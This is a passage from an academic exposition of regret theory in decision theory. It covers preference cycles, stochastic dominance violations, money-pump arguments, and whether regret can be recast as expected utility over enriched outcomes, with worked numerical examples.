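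The change removes a restriction on how advantages combine. Suppose the advantage of 18 over 8 counts as much as that of 70 over 40, and the advantage of 8 over 0 counts as much as that of 40 over 20. In the 1982 model, the advantage of 18 over 0 must then equal that of 70 over 20, because differences in choiceless utility add up. The general form also allows it to be larger or smaller. For independent lotteries over money, the theory now coincides with Fishburn's SSB utility, provided that his ψ rises with the payoff received.

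Pairwise choices can reveal ψ, up to multiplication by a positive number, but not how much of it is regret and how much is rejoicing. For example, someone who feels no regret but rejoices by d² whenever she comes out ahead has the same Q as the person above, and makes the same choice from every pair of options.

### Rotated payoffs and stochastic dominance

The cycle among D, P and S depends on the numbers. A simpler set of options produces a cycle for every regret-averse person. Let h, m and l be a high, a middle and a low payoff, and let three states be equally likely:

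| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | h | m | l |
| Y | l | h | m |
| Z | m | l | h |

The regret value of X against Y is

⅓[ψ(h, l) − ψ(h, m) − ψ(m, l)],

which is positive by the definition of regret aversion. Y against Z and Z against X give the same expression, so she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Yet all three options are the same lottery, an equal chance of h, m or l. With payoffs of 8, 4 and 0 and the utilities above, each regret value is about 0.47.

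Bikhchandani and Segal use this construction to show how widespread cycles must be. If the regret rule departs from expected utility at all, some three payoffs produce a cycle when rotated. They then give the three rotated states a tiny total probability and let all three options pay the same amount y otherwise. The common payoff contributes nothing to any regret value, so the cycle remains even though the options are almost identical. They thus find a cycle close to any option, and they also prove that there are cycles among options as far apart as one likes.

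Bikhchandani and Segal doubt that real preferences cycle when the stakes are high. It is plausible that getting 0 instead of 8 feels worse than getting 4 instead of 8 and 0 instead of 4 combined, but less plausible when each payoff is a thousand times larger. If people cycle over small sums because they do not think hard, they may stop when the decision matters. The standard regret rule cannot allow cycles over small sums while ruling them out over large ones, so Bikhchandani and Segal consider rules that do not simply average ψ over the states. Some of these allow cycles only among options that are close together.

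With the rotated payoffs, regret theory also violates first-order stochastic dominance, a condition that even Allais accepted. Adding a small bonus to Y in every state gives a new lottery, Y⁺. Since X and Y are the same lottery, Y⁺ dominates X, and anyone who respects the condition must choose Y⁺. But the regret value of X against Y was strictly positive, and it stays positive if the bonus is small enough, so a person who follows regret theory chooses X. With payoffs of 8, 4 and 0, a bonus worth 0.1 units of choiceless utility in each state lowers the regret value from 0.47 to 0.14, and she still chooses X. The bonus must be worth about 0.14 units before she switches to Y⁺.

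Quiggin (1990), in *Stochastic Dominance in Regret Theory*, proved that such violations are, in general, "not merely permitted but required". They arise because, if ψ differs from a plain difference in utilities, rotating some set of three payoffs in one direction or the other leaves a surplus in favour of one option. Adding a bonus too small to offset that surplus makes the other option stochastically dominant, but still not preferred.

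Regret theory does respect dominance within states. If one option pays at least as much as another in every state and more in some, no term of the sum is negative and at least one is positive. This rule does not apply to X and Y⁺, because X pays more in state 1 and less in the other two. Quiggin characterised the exact dominance rule that regret theory obeys, which is stronger than dominance within states but weaker than the usual stochastic dominance. An example with two equally likely states shows how it goes beyond dominance within states. If one option pays h and then l, and the other pays l and then h, the two terms cancel and the person is indifferent. Adding even a small bonus to one option makes the person prefer it, as stochastic dominance requires, even though neither option is better in both states.

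Intransitivity alone does not cause the violations. *Stochastic dominance in nonlinear utility theory* (1989) applies several degrees of stochastic dominance to a utility model that allows cycles. For independent lotteries and an increasing ψ, if L first-degree dominates M, then L does at least as well as M against any third lottery N, so ψ(L, N) ≥ ψ(M, N). Setting N equal to M gives ψ(L, M) ≥ ψ(M, M) = 0, so M is not preferred to L. The violations require both correlated payoffs and a ψ that does not reduce to utility differences.

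How damaging they are depends on why dominance is convincing. Someone who chooses X over Y⁺ avoids the state in which she would have received the low payoff and missed the high one, which is worth something to her if regret is a real harm. But she gives up money for a lottery that is no better than the one she rejects, merely because its payoffs fall in different states. A person who ignored the rejected option after choosing would do better by her own ranking of payoffs.

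### Choosing from three or more options

A rule for comparing pairs cannot determine a choice among D, P and S, because each loses to one of the others. Loomes and Sugden proposed a generalisation in which the satisfaction from an option depends on the rest of the menu. Each option on a given menu then has an expected satisfaction, and at least one option has the highest. The cycle among pairs remains, but the person can still choose from all three. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, later gave axioms for choice from any number of options, under which the preference between two options depends on what else is available.

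Many rules fit this description. One of them averages the person's regret over the options she rejects. P has an expected choiceless utility of 1.02. Her expected regret from choosing it is 0.3 × 1.3² = 0.507 when she thinks of D and 0.4 × 1² = 0.4 when she thinks of S. The average is about 0.45, so P is worth 0.57. The table gives the values under this rule and two others:

| Option | Average regret over rejected options | Average rejoicing, no regret | Regret against the best payoff in each state |
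|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.12 | **1.75** | −0.37 |
| P | **0.57** | 1.60 | **0.11** |
| S | 0.25 | 1.55 | −0.35 |

The person who feels only regret chooses P from the full menu, although she chooses S when only P and S are available. D therefore affects her choice even though she doesn't take it. The person who feels only rejoicing makes the same choices as she does from every pair, but takes D from the full menu. With more than two options, it therefore matters whether ψ reflects regret or rejoicing.

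Averaging allows options that no one would choose to change the choice among the others. If the menu gains three copies of D that pay slightly less than 18 in state 1 and nothing otherwise, most of the rejected options resemble D. The regret of missing its prize then gets more weight, and the person switches from P to D. A salesman could steer her choice by adding inferior goods to the menu. In 1994 Quiggin ruled this out by requiring that adding an option not change the choice if another option on the menu pays at least as much in every state. He showed that regret can then depend only on the payoff received and the best payoff available in the same state, as it does for Braun and Muermann's insurance customer. The last column of the table follows this rule, so the inferior copies of D do not affect it.

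Fishburn's theory offers a different solution: let chance choose. Even when every option loses to another, some mixture of the options is beaten by none of them. For D, P and S, the mixture gives D a probability of about 0.09, P about 0.41 and S about 0.50. Each option's share is proportional to the regret value between the other two. Against D, for example, the mixture gains 0.41 × 0.48 from the chance of P and loses 0.50 × 0.4 from the chance of S. These amounts are equal before rounding, so the mixture ties with D. It ties with P and S in the same way.

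Such a mixture always exists for a finite menu. This can be shown with a game in which two players each name an option, and the player whose option loses pays the other its regret value. The game is symmetric, so von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees each player a random strategy that at least breaks even, on average, against any option. That strategy is the mixture. Kreweras had already applied the idea to cyclic preferences in 1961. *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) shows that optimal choices are also tractable in the state-by-state version of Fishburn's model, the version that applies here.

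If the draw selects P, the person then holds an option she likes less than S, so an offer of S can tempt her to switch. The mixture therefore solves her problem only if she keeps the option drawn.

### The money pump

Suppose she holds D, the state is still unknown, and a trader offers her a series of swaps. D⁻ denotes D less a small fee that lowers her choiceless utility by 0.02 in every state.

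1. The trader offers P for D. Its regret value against D is 0.48, so she accepts.
2. He offers S for P. Its regret value against P is 0.086, so she accepts again.
3. He offers D⁻ for S. The fee reduces the regret value of D against S from 0.4 to about 0.33, so she accepts once more.

She is back where she started, less the fee, because she treated every offer as if it were the last. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this myopic choice and agrees that this version of the argument is weak. Losing money to someone who knows more than you do is no sign of irrationality, so she must know all the offers in advance for her loss to count against her. But then she can reason backwards from the last one. She knows that she would give up S for D⁻, so accepting S would mean ending up with D⁻. She prefers P to D⁻, so she would refuse S and keep P. This means that at the start she is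 choosing between D and P. She takes P, refuses the next offer and pays nothing.

Loomes and Sugden had answered the argument in 1987 with their theory of larger menus. They showed that a person with cyclic pairwise preferences need not keep trading round the cycle for ever, and that no one can pump her "into bankruptcy". In the example, she sees a menu of D, P, S and D⁻. D⁻ provides nothing that D does not, so by the rule in the last column she wants P and accepts the first swap. When the trader offers S, she can still reach D⁻ and its large prize, so she still prefers P to S and stops there.

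Seeing the whole menu protects her here partly because the rule picks P. If it had picked S, she would have accepted the first two swaps as planned. With only S and D⁻ left, she would then have preferred D⁻ and paid the fee. Gustafsson shows that this can happen to what he calls a naive chooser, who makes the best plan without asking whether she will keep to it. His rule excludes an option if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. At the start, this rule excludes D⁻ but permits S, so she can plan to end with S and then swap it for D⁻.

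### Pumps that work against foresight

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a sequence of offers that exploits people who reason backwards. The trader offers the same swaps but repeats any offer she refuses, up to a total of three offers. Suppose she has accepted P and he offers S. If she accepts, she will end up with D⁻. If she refuses, he will offer S again and she will take it then. She prefers D⁻ to S, so she accepts. Similar reasoning shows that she will end up with S if she refuses the first offer, so she accepts that too, makes all three swaps and pays.

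This reasoning assumes that she would still trust herself to choose rationally after an irrational refusal, even though the refusal would give her a reason to doubt it. In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, Rabinowicz (2001) devised a sequence in which backward reasoning again leads to self-defeating behaviour, but the person forgoes a sure bonus and pays the trader nothing.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, turned the forgone bonus into a payment. In their upfront money pump, she again starts with D, and accepting any offer ends the sequence:

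1. The trader offers D⁻ for D. In other words, she can pay the fee to keep D.
2. If she refuses, he offers S for D.
3. If she refuses again, he offers P for D.

At the last offer she would take P. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between S and P, and would take S. So at the first offer she is choosing between D⁻ and S. She takes D⁻ and pays the fee immediately, although she could have kept D without paying by refusing every offer.

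The argument no longer depends on how she would behave after a mistake. Suppose that it is rational to refuse the first offer. Then she reaches the second offer still trusting her own rationality. If refusing that offer were rational too, she would expect to take P at the third, but she prefers S to P, so refusing the second offer would be irrational. She would therefore take S, and since she prefers D⁻ to S, refusing the first offer could not have been rational. By adding more offers, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extract over a million dollars from someone whose preferences remain cyclic after every one-cent deduction.

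Gustafsson holds that such traders need only be possible, however rare they are, because whether a person is rational cannot depend on whom she happens to meet.

However, the upfront pump assumes that pairwise preferences decide each step. At the second offer, the person compares S with P as if they were the only options, but she still owns D and could keep it. If her regret depends on everything still available, the relevant values are those for the full menu, 0.11 for P and −0.35 for S, so she refuses S and later takes P. She foresees this and also prefers P to D⁻, so she refuses to pay at the start. The 1987 reply therefore still works against the upfront pump in this example.

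A small change to the offers defeats it. Let her start with P. The trader lets her pay the fee to keep P and hear no more offers, swap P for D, or decline both. If she declines, he withdraws D for good and offers S for P. With only P and S left, she would take S, so declining at the start means ending up with S. D is still available when she makes her first choice, so she judges the options by their values on the full menu. P less the fee is worth 0.06, S is worth −0.35 and D −0.37. She therefore pays to keep P, which she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer. She has seen the whole menu and reasoned backwards correctly. She loses money because she prefers P to S while D is available and S to P once it has gone, which makes it worth paying to stop herself from choosing later.

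She would escape the pump if she kept comparing her options with D after the trader withdrew it. She would then keep P at the last step, and so would have no reason to pay at the first. Gustafsson excludes this with his principle of decision-tree separability, which says that how rational a choice is cannot depend on parts of the decision problem that the person can no longer reach. The principle is natural if only future outcomes matter, but less so in regret theory, since people can regret an opportunity long after it has gone. But a person who escapes the pump this way needs to keep track of every option she has ever passed up, and to let each of them influence her later choices.

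She could also make a plan and stick to it. Rabinowicz accepts that no one can exploit such a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because its demands apply to each action separately and not to the sequence as a whole. If so, a rational person may not stick to a plan that would protect her, but it is also less clear that a bad sequence proves any of her choices irrational. Rabinowicz himself questions whether exploitability proves irrationality.

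### What the pump has to assume

Another defence, which Gustafsson calls self-regulation, is to avoid any step that could lead to a result one would not choose from the full menu. Someone who does this refuses to pay in the upfront pump, because she would never choose D⁻ while D was available. Gustafsson mainly objects that the argument from trust in one's own rationality still applies to her. He also designs a pump for her that uses the rotated payoffs again.

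Suppose she owns a gamble G that gives her D, S or P with equal probability. The trader offers to let her keep G, with no more offers, for one fee. If she refuses, chance decides which of the three she gets, and he then offers to swap it for the one she prefers to it, for two fees. He offers P if she has D, D if she has S, and S if she has P. If the fees were small enough, she would accept every time. Refusing the first offer therefore amounts to choosing a gamble H, which gives the same three options with the same probabilities, but in rotated order and with two fees deducted. Gustafsson concludes that she should pay the single fee, because H offers the same chances at a higher price.

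This conclusion relies on a dominance principle that ignores which events the prizes fall in, and regret theory rejects that principle. H gives her the option she prefers in every event. Before fees, its regret value against G is a third of 0.48 + 0.086 + 0.4, or about 0.32, so with small fees she prefers H and does not pay upfront. A critic may be right that this preference is irrational, since H is the same gamble as G minus the fees. But this is the objection from stochastic dominance again, and someone who has already rejected that objection has no reason to accept it here.

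Cubitt and Sugden (2001) reached a more general result in *On money pumps*. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and a requirement of maximal opportunism (roughly, readiness to take the gains on offer). Behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They showed that choices come from a single ranking and obey the sure-thing principle only by combining maximal opportunism with two further conditions. A person can therefore avoid being pumped without having transitive preferences, and the case for transitivity depends on the further conditions as much as on the threat of losing money.

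The remaining reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Someone may prefer D⁻ to S but prefer S to "D⁻ when I could have kept D", in which case she refuses to pay in the upfront pump. Gustafsson objects that with no limit on such descriptions, any sequence of choices would count as consistent. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, and argues that having passed up a free D does not make outcomes different in this sense. Loomes and Sugden's defence of regret implies that it does, because they count what a person has forgone as part of the outcome she gets.

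## Is regret theory expected utility over richer outcomes? The debate from 1975

The cycle among D, P and S breaks the transitivity axiom only if P is the same option when the alternative is D as when it is S. Loomes and Sugden's defence of regret implies that it is not. Someone who gets nothing from P has missed 4 if she turned down S, but has missed nothing if she turned down D. An enriched outcome includes in its description what the person has forgone, such as "receiving 0 where the other option would have paid 8". If outcomes are described this way, each of the three options counts as two, one for each alternative, and a person whose preferences seem to cycle may have one consistent ranking of all six. Regret theory would then be expected utility theory with more detailed outcomes, as Bell suggested in 1982, and not a rival to it. Critics have objected since at least 1975 that such descriptions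 preserve the axioms only by depriving them of content.

### Expected utility over pairs of payoffs

An enriched outcome is a pair (x, y), where x is the payoff a person receives and y is what the other option would have paid in the same state. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem puts no restriction on what the outcomes are. So if her preferences over lotteries on such pairs are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy independence, she maximises the expected value of some utility function m(x, y).

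Let options A and B pay xᵢ and yᵢ in state i, which has probability pᵢ. If she chooses A, she gets the pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) in state i. If she chooses B, she gets (yᵢ, xᵢ). The expected utilities are

EU(A over B) = p₁m(x₁, y₁) + … + pₙm(xₙ, yₙ)

EU(B over A) = p₁m(y₁, x₁) + … + pₙm(yₙ, xₙ).

She finds A at least as good as B if and only if the difference is not negative:

p₁[m(x₁, y₁) − m(y₁, x₁)] + … + pₙ[m(xₙ, yₙ) − m(yₙ, xₙ)] ≥ 0.

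With ψ(x, y) = m(x, y) − m(y, x), this is the regret rule. Swapping x and y reverses the sign of ψ, so skew-symmetry needs no separate assumption. Conversely, any regret function ψ can be derived from at least one utility function, m(x, y) = ½ψ(x, y). The regret rule and expected utility over pairs therefore allow exactly the same behaviour in choices between two options.

The person in the earlier example feels no rejoicing, and her regret is the square of the shortfall in choiceless utility:

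m(x, y) = c(x) − (max(0, c(y) − c(x)))².

If she chooses P over D, she feels regret only in state 1, where P pays 8 and D would have paid 18. The shortfall is 1.3, so her expected regret is 0.3 × 1.69 = 0.507. Subtracting this from P's expected choiceless utility of 1.02 leaves 0.513. The other values follow in the same way:

| Option chosen | Option turned down | Expected choiceless utility | Expected regret | Value |
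|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | P | 1.00 | 0.294 | 0.706 |
| P | S | 1.02 | 0.400 | 0.620 |
| P | D | 1.02 | 0.507 | 0.513 |
| D | S | 0.90 | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| D | P | 0.90 | 0.867 | 0.033 |
| S | D | 1.00 | 1.200 | −0.200 |

She still chooses P over D, S over P, and D over S, by the same margins as before (0.48, 0.086 and 0.4). But the six values form a single order, so the cycle is gone. S is the best entry when she turns down P to get it and the worst when she turns down D.

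The cycle also disappears for the rotated payoffs, but in a different way. Let X pay 8, 4 and 0 in three equally likely states, Y pay 0, 8 and 4, and Z pay 4, 0 and 8. Choosing X over Y, Y over Z or Z over X gives an equal chance of the same three pairs, (8, 0), (4, 8) and (0, 4). The three preferences that seemed to form a cycle are therefore the same preference.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in this way to decisions with any number of options. They respond to statisticians who had objected that a utility function which depends on unrealised outcomes violates the axioms, and argue that the violations appear only when preferences are taken to be about realised outcomes alone. They also identify the axiom that separates the two theories, which is that a person is indifferent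 to what the other options would have paid as long as her own chances stay the same. If she satisfies this axiom, her utility depends only on what she receives, as in ordinary expected utility.

Violations of independence also disappear. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem with prizes of 3,000 and 4,000, if outcomes are only amounts of money, the second choice mixes each option from the first with the same chance of nothing. If outcomes are pairs and the lotteries are drawn separately, the two options are no longer mixed with the same thing. The riskier option gains a 15 percent chance of "4,000 where the other option paid nothing", and the safer one gains a 15 percent chance of "nothing where the other option paid 4,000". Independence only concerns mixtures with a common third lottery, so the two choices don't violate it.

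### What choices between two options cannot reveal

The drawback of this consistency is that choices between two options reveal ψ but not m. Let h be any symmetric function, so that h(x, y) = h(y, x). Replacing m with m + h leaves ψ unchanged, because h(x, y) − h(y, x) is zero, so every choice between two options also stays the same.

One symmetric function is the squared difference in choiceless utility, (c(x) − c(y))². Adding it to the utility function above removes all the regret and replaces it with rejoicing, because m becomes

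c(x) + (max(0, c(x) − c(y)))².

The six values are now 2.10 for D over S, 1.89 for P over D, 1.70 for S over D, 1.41 for D over P, 1.40 for S over P and 1.31 for P over S. The margin within each pair has not changed, but S over P has fallen from first place to fifth, and S over D has risen from last to third. Her choices from pairs are consistent with either order of the six values, so they cannot show which one she has, if she has any.

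However, choosing lets her compare each enriched lottery with only one other. From a menu of P and S, she can have P over S or S over P, which differ only in that every pair (x, y) in one is (y, x) in the other. No menu of two offers both P over S and P over D, yet completeness requires her to rank these as well, and the theorem cannot fix m without such rankings.

Koch and colleagues accept this requirement and argue that such comparisons can matter in practice. For example, a government that can afford a programme in only one of two cities has to compare a policy's results in one population with its results in another. But a person who picks between two menus for herself also rejects one. If what she forgoes is part of the outcome, the description of her choice has to include the rejected menu, and she is again comparing two options that no one else's menu contains.

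Other evidence can narrow down m. A person who feels only regret chooses P from the full menu of D, P and S, while one who feels only rejoicing chooses D. The amount someone would pay not to learn a forgone result is also evidence of regret. And people can judge whether it is worse to get nothing after passing up 4 or after passing up 8, even if they never choose between the two. But expected utility theory usually derives utilities from choices, whereas here part of the utility function depends on judgements or on assumptions about larger menus.

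### Tversky's objection and what remains testable

If outcomes are enriched to include what the person gave up, choices from pairs can never violate transitivity. Each enriched lottery can be paired only with its mirror image, in which the received and forgone outcomes are swapped. A violation would require comparisons among at least three options, and here each option is compared with only one other.

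Tversky raised the general worry in 1975, after considering a reply to Allais that appealed to regret. He wrote that if nothing limits how consequences may be interpreted, they can always be made to satisfy the axioms, and then "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote this passage alongside a 1968 complaint by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Raiffa thought this flexibility had a drawback, because one outcome of zero was no longer the same as another.

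Tversky's point is correct if a description of an outcome may mention anything, including the menu. One could then give a utility of 1 to whatever a person takes from each menu and 0 to whatever she leaves, and every possible set of choices from pairs would maximise utility. But not every set does so if outcomes are described only by the payoff received and the payoff forgone. The rule must then be linear in the joint distribution of the two payoffs, because each pair of payoffs contributes its probability times a fixed number, ψ(x, y), whatever else might have happened.

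Linearity has consequences that an experiment could check, even when nothing is known about ψ in advance. Consider three choices between an option F and an option G, where an event with probability p decides what both of them pay:

| Choice | If the event occurs | If it does not | She is indifferent when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F pays 18, G pays 4 | F pays 0, G pays 4 | p = 0.25 |
| 2 | F pays 8, G pays 0 | F pays 0, G pays 4 | p ≈ 0.30 |
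| 3 | F pays 18, G pays 4 | F pays 0, G pays 8 | p ≈ 0.43 |

The last column uses the values of ψ from the example, such as ψ(18, 4) = 6 and ψ(4, 0) = 2. In the first choice, indifference requires 6p = 2(1 − p), so p is 0.25. In general, the odds p/(1 − p) at which she is indifferent are ψ(4, 0)/ψ(18, 4) in choice 1, ψ(4, 0)/ψ(8, 0) in choice 2 and ψ(8, 0)/ψ(18, 4) in choice 3. So for every ψ, the odds in choice 3 must equal the odds in choice 1 divided by those in choice 2. Someone who is indifferent at 0.25 and 0.30 in the first two choices but at 0.6 in the third is not maximising the expected value of any utility function over pairs.

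The sure-thing principle is another consequence. When a single draw from a hundred tickets decides all the payoffs in the Allais problem, a person who chooses P₁ over P₂ should also choose P₃ over P₄. Baccelli and Mongin use this against a popular defence of the usual answers, P₁ and P₄. The defence relabels the zero on ticket 1 as "0 with regret" for P₂ and "0 without regret" for P₄, which makes them different outcomes, so the sure-thing principle no longer applies. Baccelli and Mongin object that the relabelling is incomplete, since someone who chose P₁ would regret missing 5 million on tickets 2 to 11. They then show that a complete account of regret does not support the two labels. On ticket 1, the other option pays 1 million in both choices, so both zeros become the same enriched outcome, "0 where the other option paid 1 million".

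They conclude that a theory of regret can keep the sure-thing principle or reproduce the Allais choices, but not both. Disappointment does reproduce the choices, since a zero is 1.39 million below the average payoff of P₂ and only 0.5 million below that of P₄. But disappointment compares payoffs in different states, so it breaks the principle. This conclusion holds only for the single ticket, because the sure-thing principle does not connect the two choices when the draws are separate. Baccelli and Mongin acknowledge that Loomes and Sugden obtain the Allais choices with separate draws, but regard separate draws as a special assumption.

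They also complain that most redescriptions satisfy an axiom only vacuously. They would prefer an account in which the axiom and a person's first choice together implied her second. Expected utility over pairs meets this standard better for independence than for transitivity, because linearity, given ψ, predicts new choices from old ones, while transitivity predicts nothing about choices from pairs of options.

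The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, replying to Mongin and Baccelli (2020) on his website, would keep the expected utility rule and restrict the utility function instead. He reports that their paper, *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, calls this approach to regret "utterly unpractical", and he accepts that they may be right for some applications. Yet Loomes and Sugden's formula, m(x, y) = c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y)), already has the form he recommends. Schwarz also thinks it unfortunate that "expected utility theory" names both a theory of choice among material goods and a theory in which utility can depend on anything a person cares about. Regret theory contradicts the first theory and, at least for choices between two options, is a special case of the second.

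### Whether regret is reasonable

A preference can satisfy the axioms over enriched outcomes and still not be sensible. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil showed this in 2025 with a game of Russian roulette, which Koch and colleagues discuss. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. A utility function over pairs of outcomes gives 1 for surviving with the first gun when the second would have killed, ½ for surviving with the second when the first would have killed, and 0 otherwise. If the guns are independent, choosing the first has an expected utility of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and choosing the second has ½ × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42, so maximizing expected utility means choosing the gun that is more likely to kill.

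Koch and colleagues answer that a utility function has to suit its setting, and that the same numbers can be reasonable elsewhere. Suppose a judge either releases people before trial or imposes bail, and that 5/6 of those released and 6/7 of those on bail are not rearrested. If each person's result under release is independent of their result under bail, bail prevents a rearrest in 1/7 of cases and causes a rearrest in 5/42 of cases. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could choose release.

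Regret theory cannot favor the deadlier gun, because m is the same whichever option a person chooses. With only two payoffs, life and death, the regret value of the safer gun is (6/42 − 5/42) × ψ(life, death), which is positive for anyone who prefers life. The example therefore shows that the axioms are permissive, but not that regret itself is unreasonable.

*Regret, recrimination and rationality* (Sugden 1985) addresses that question and grew out of several years of discussion with Loomes. Regret, in the sense the theory requires, is the painful thought that another choice would have turned out better. Recrimination is blaming oneself for having chosen badly. A person who declines an unfair bet may feel regret if the bet wins, but she has no reason to blame herself, because she made the right decision given what she knew.

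Separating regret from self-blame protects regret theory from the objection that a sensible person would not blame herself for bad luck. But it means the theory has to leave self-blame out. Someone who gets 0 where the other option paid 8 has more to blame herself for if the 8 was almost certain than if it was unlikely, but the pair (0, 8) is the same in both cases. If self-blame mattered, the value of a pair would depend on the probabilities, and the rule would no longer be linear in them. The theory would also be circular, since whether she chose badly depends on her preferences, and her preferences would depend on how much she expected to blame herself.

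A critic can then ask why anyone should care about a forgone payoff once blame is set aside. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* prompted this response in a 2026 post of the same title on Gelman's blog. The post's writer sees no appeal in such utility functions and has never thought that regret makes sense as a concept in decision theory. Loomes and Sugden's comparison with ordinary tastes is still the best answer. If a person will feel worse, ignoring the feeling when she chooses does not prevent it. But this answer gives people who won't feel worse no reason to start caring about forgone payoffs.

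### When two outcomes count as different

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on redescription. He would count two outcomes as distinct if and only if they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson relied on the same principle in his defence of money pumps.

The principle works well for an example by the economist Amartya Sen, which Baccelli and Mongin describe. A guest who is offered three slices of cake takes the middle one. When only the middle and smallest slices are on offer, she takes the smallest. She seems to prefer the middle slice to the smallest in the first case and the reverse in the second. But if she is too polite to take the largest slice available, then "the middle slice when a larger one is left" and "the middle slice when it is the largest" are different outcomes. She can plainly be rational in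 preferring the first to the second, so her choices are consistent.

Broome's principle makes transitivity a real constraint again, since a cycle counts as irrational whenever no rational preference separates the outcomes. But applying it to regret requires first answering the earlier question of whether regret is rational. If it is rational to prefer "0 where the other option paid nothing" to "0 where the other option paid 8", the person who chooses among D, P and S has six options and no cycle. If it isn't, each such pair is a single outcome, so she has three options and violates transitivity.

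Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" can also mean two things here. It can mean that a preference fits with the person's other preferences and aims, whatever they are. The limit then excludes very little, because almost any aversion can fit with something. "Rational" can also mean that the aims themselves are justified. A decision theorist then has to judge whether politeness, or dislike of missing out, is a good reason to give up cake or money, and most decision theory avoids such judgements.

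James Dreier objected in 1996 that a preference someone could rationally have may not be the one she does have. The students in Tversky's experiment probably cycled because they overlooked small differences between chances of winning. Describing their outcomes so that each choice looked like a way of avoiding regret would be false and would hide a real inconsistency. Dreier proposed instead to distinguish outcomes only when the person actually prefers one to the other, and to ask her if in doubt.

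Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best available principle, though it is hard to apply. A guest can easily explain that she was being polite, but someone who says she chose the sure million to avoid regret has not confirmed any particular list of enriched outcomes, because regret could enter her preferences in several ways. Experiments can also provide evidence. In the one Zeelenberg summarised, subjects tended to choose so that they would not learn what the rejected gamble paid. This is a good reason to think that some people distinguish these outcomes, but it doesn't tell us which people do, or whether the distinction explains their cycles.

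### Desires about what might have been

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, treat regret as one example of a more general kind of desire, in which how good the actual result is depends on something that did not happen. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal rights to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than give it directly to Ann or to Bob. Expected utility over who gets the kidney cannot represent this preference, because the value of the coin toss is an average of the values of its two results and cannot be higher than both. Yet the preference is easy to understand. If Bob dies after losing the toss, he at least could have lived, just as someone who turned down a secure job and became unemployed could have been employed.

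Bradley and Stefánsson derive their account from Richard Jeffrey's theory, rather than by enriching outcomes within Savage's. Jeffrey's theory assigns a desirability to any proposition, such as "she chooses D". A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability given that the proposition is true. An important advantage is that this average is the same however finely one divides up these ways.

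The D, P and S example shows how this works. Suppose that she chooses D over P. With probability 0.7 she gets nothing. Of this, 0.3 comes from state 2, where P pays 8 and the pair is worth −2.89, and 0.4 from state 3, where P pays nothing and the pair is worth 0. The average desirability of getting nothing is therefore about −1.24. If she chooses D over S instead, S always pays 4 when D pays nothing, and the average is −1. Using these averages gives

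D over P: 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1.24 ≈ 0.03

D over S: 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2.

These are the values in the table of six. A theorist can thus describe the outcome as "0" and still account for regret, if the desirability of "0" can vary with the choice. In Savage's theory, each outcome has one utility, so its description has to include everything the person cares about.

To represent regret, the theory also needs propositions about what would have happened, so Bradley and Stefánsson add them. Preferences that depend on such propositions can then maximise desirability, even when they do not maximise expected utility over actual results. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality does not require people to maximise expected utility in that narrower sense.

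The main argument on the other side comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1952 that if a coin lands heads it cannot also land tails, so there is no reason for the choice of prize on heads to be "contaminated" by the prize on tails. Broome cited the argument with approval and asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the argument confuses two ideas, either of which a person can accept without the other. The first is ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters. The second is separability, the condition behind the sure-thing principle, which holds that a comparison between two options depends only on the states in which they differ.

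Regret theory keeps separability but gives up ethical actualism. The prize on tails does not affect the comparison on heads, as Samuelson wanted. But the value of getting nothing on heads depends on what another choice would have paid on heads, and that payment, like the prize on tails, never happened. An argument for expected utility over money needs both separability and ethical actualism, and Samuelson's remark about heads and tails supports only separability.

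Tversky's worry also applies to this framework. If desires about what might have been are unrestricted, nearly any choice can be described as maximising desirability, so the description explains little. Jeffrey himself agreed with Savage that the usual Allais choices reveal an error of judgement. The philosopher Lara Buchak attributes the same choices to a special concern with risk instead of regret. Bradley and Stefánsson count it as an advantage of their theory that, unlike Buchak's, it also covers the kidney case. But a theory that can represent both regret and fairness still needs evidence about which desire, if either, is behind a particular choice.

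### What the person learns afterwards

Bradley and Stefánsson use regret to explain the Allais choices even when a single ticket decides the payoffs. Someone who takes the risky option in the second choice and gets nothing can tell herself that she would probably have got nothing anyway. The regret rule cannot account for this thought, because it compares the two payoffs on the ticket that was drawn. The thought makes sense only if she never finds out which ticket was drawn.

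Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, make regret depend on what a person believes after the result. She considers everything she has learned, works out the highest payoff she could have expected from another choice, and feels regret if this is more than she received. Her utility is

payoff received − θ·φ(best expected payoff in hindsight − payoff received),

where φ is increasing, φ(0) = 0, and θ measures how much she cares about regret.

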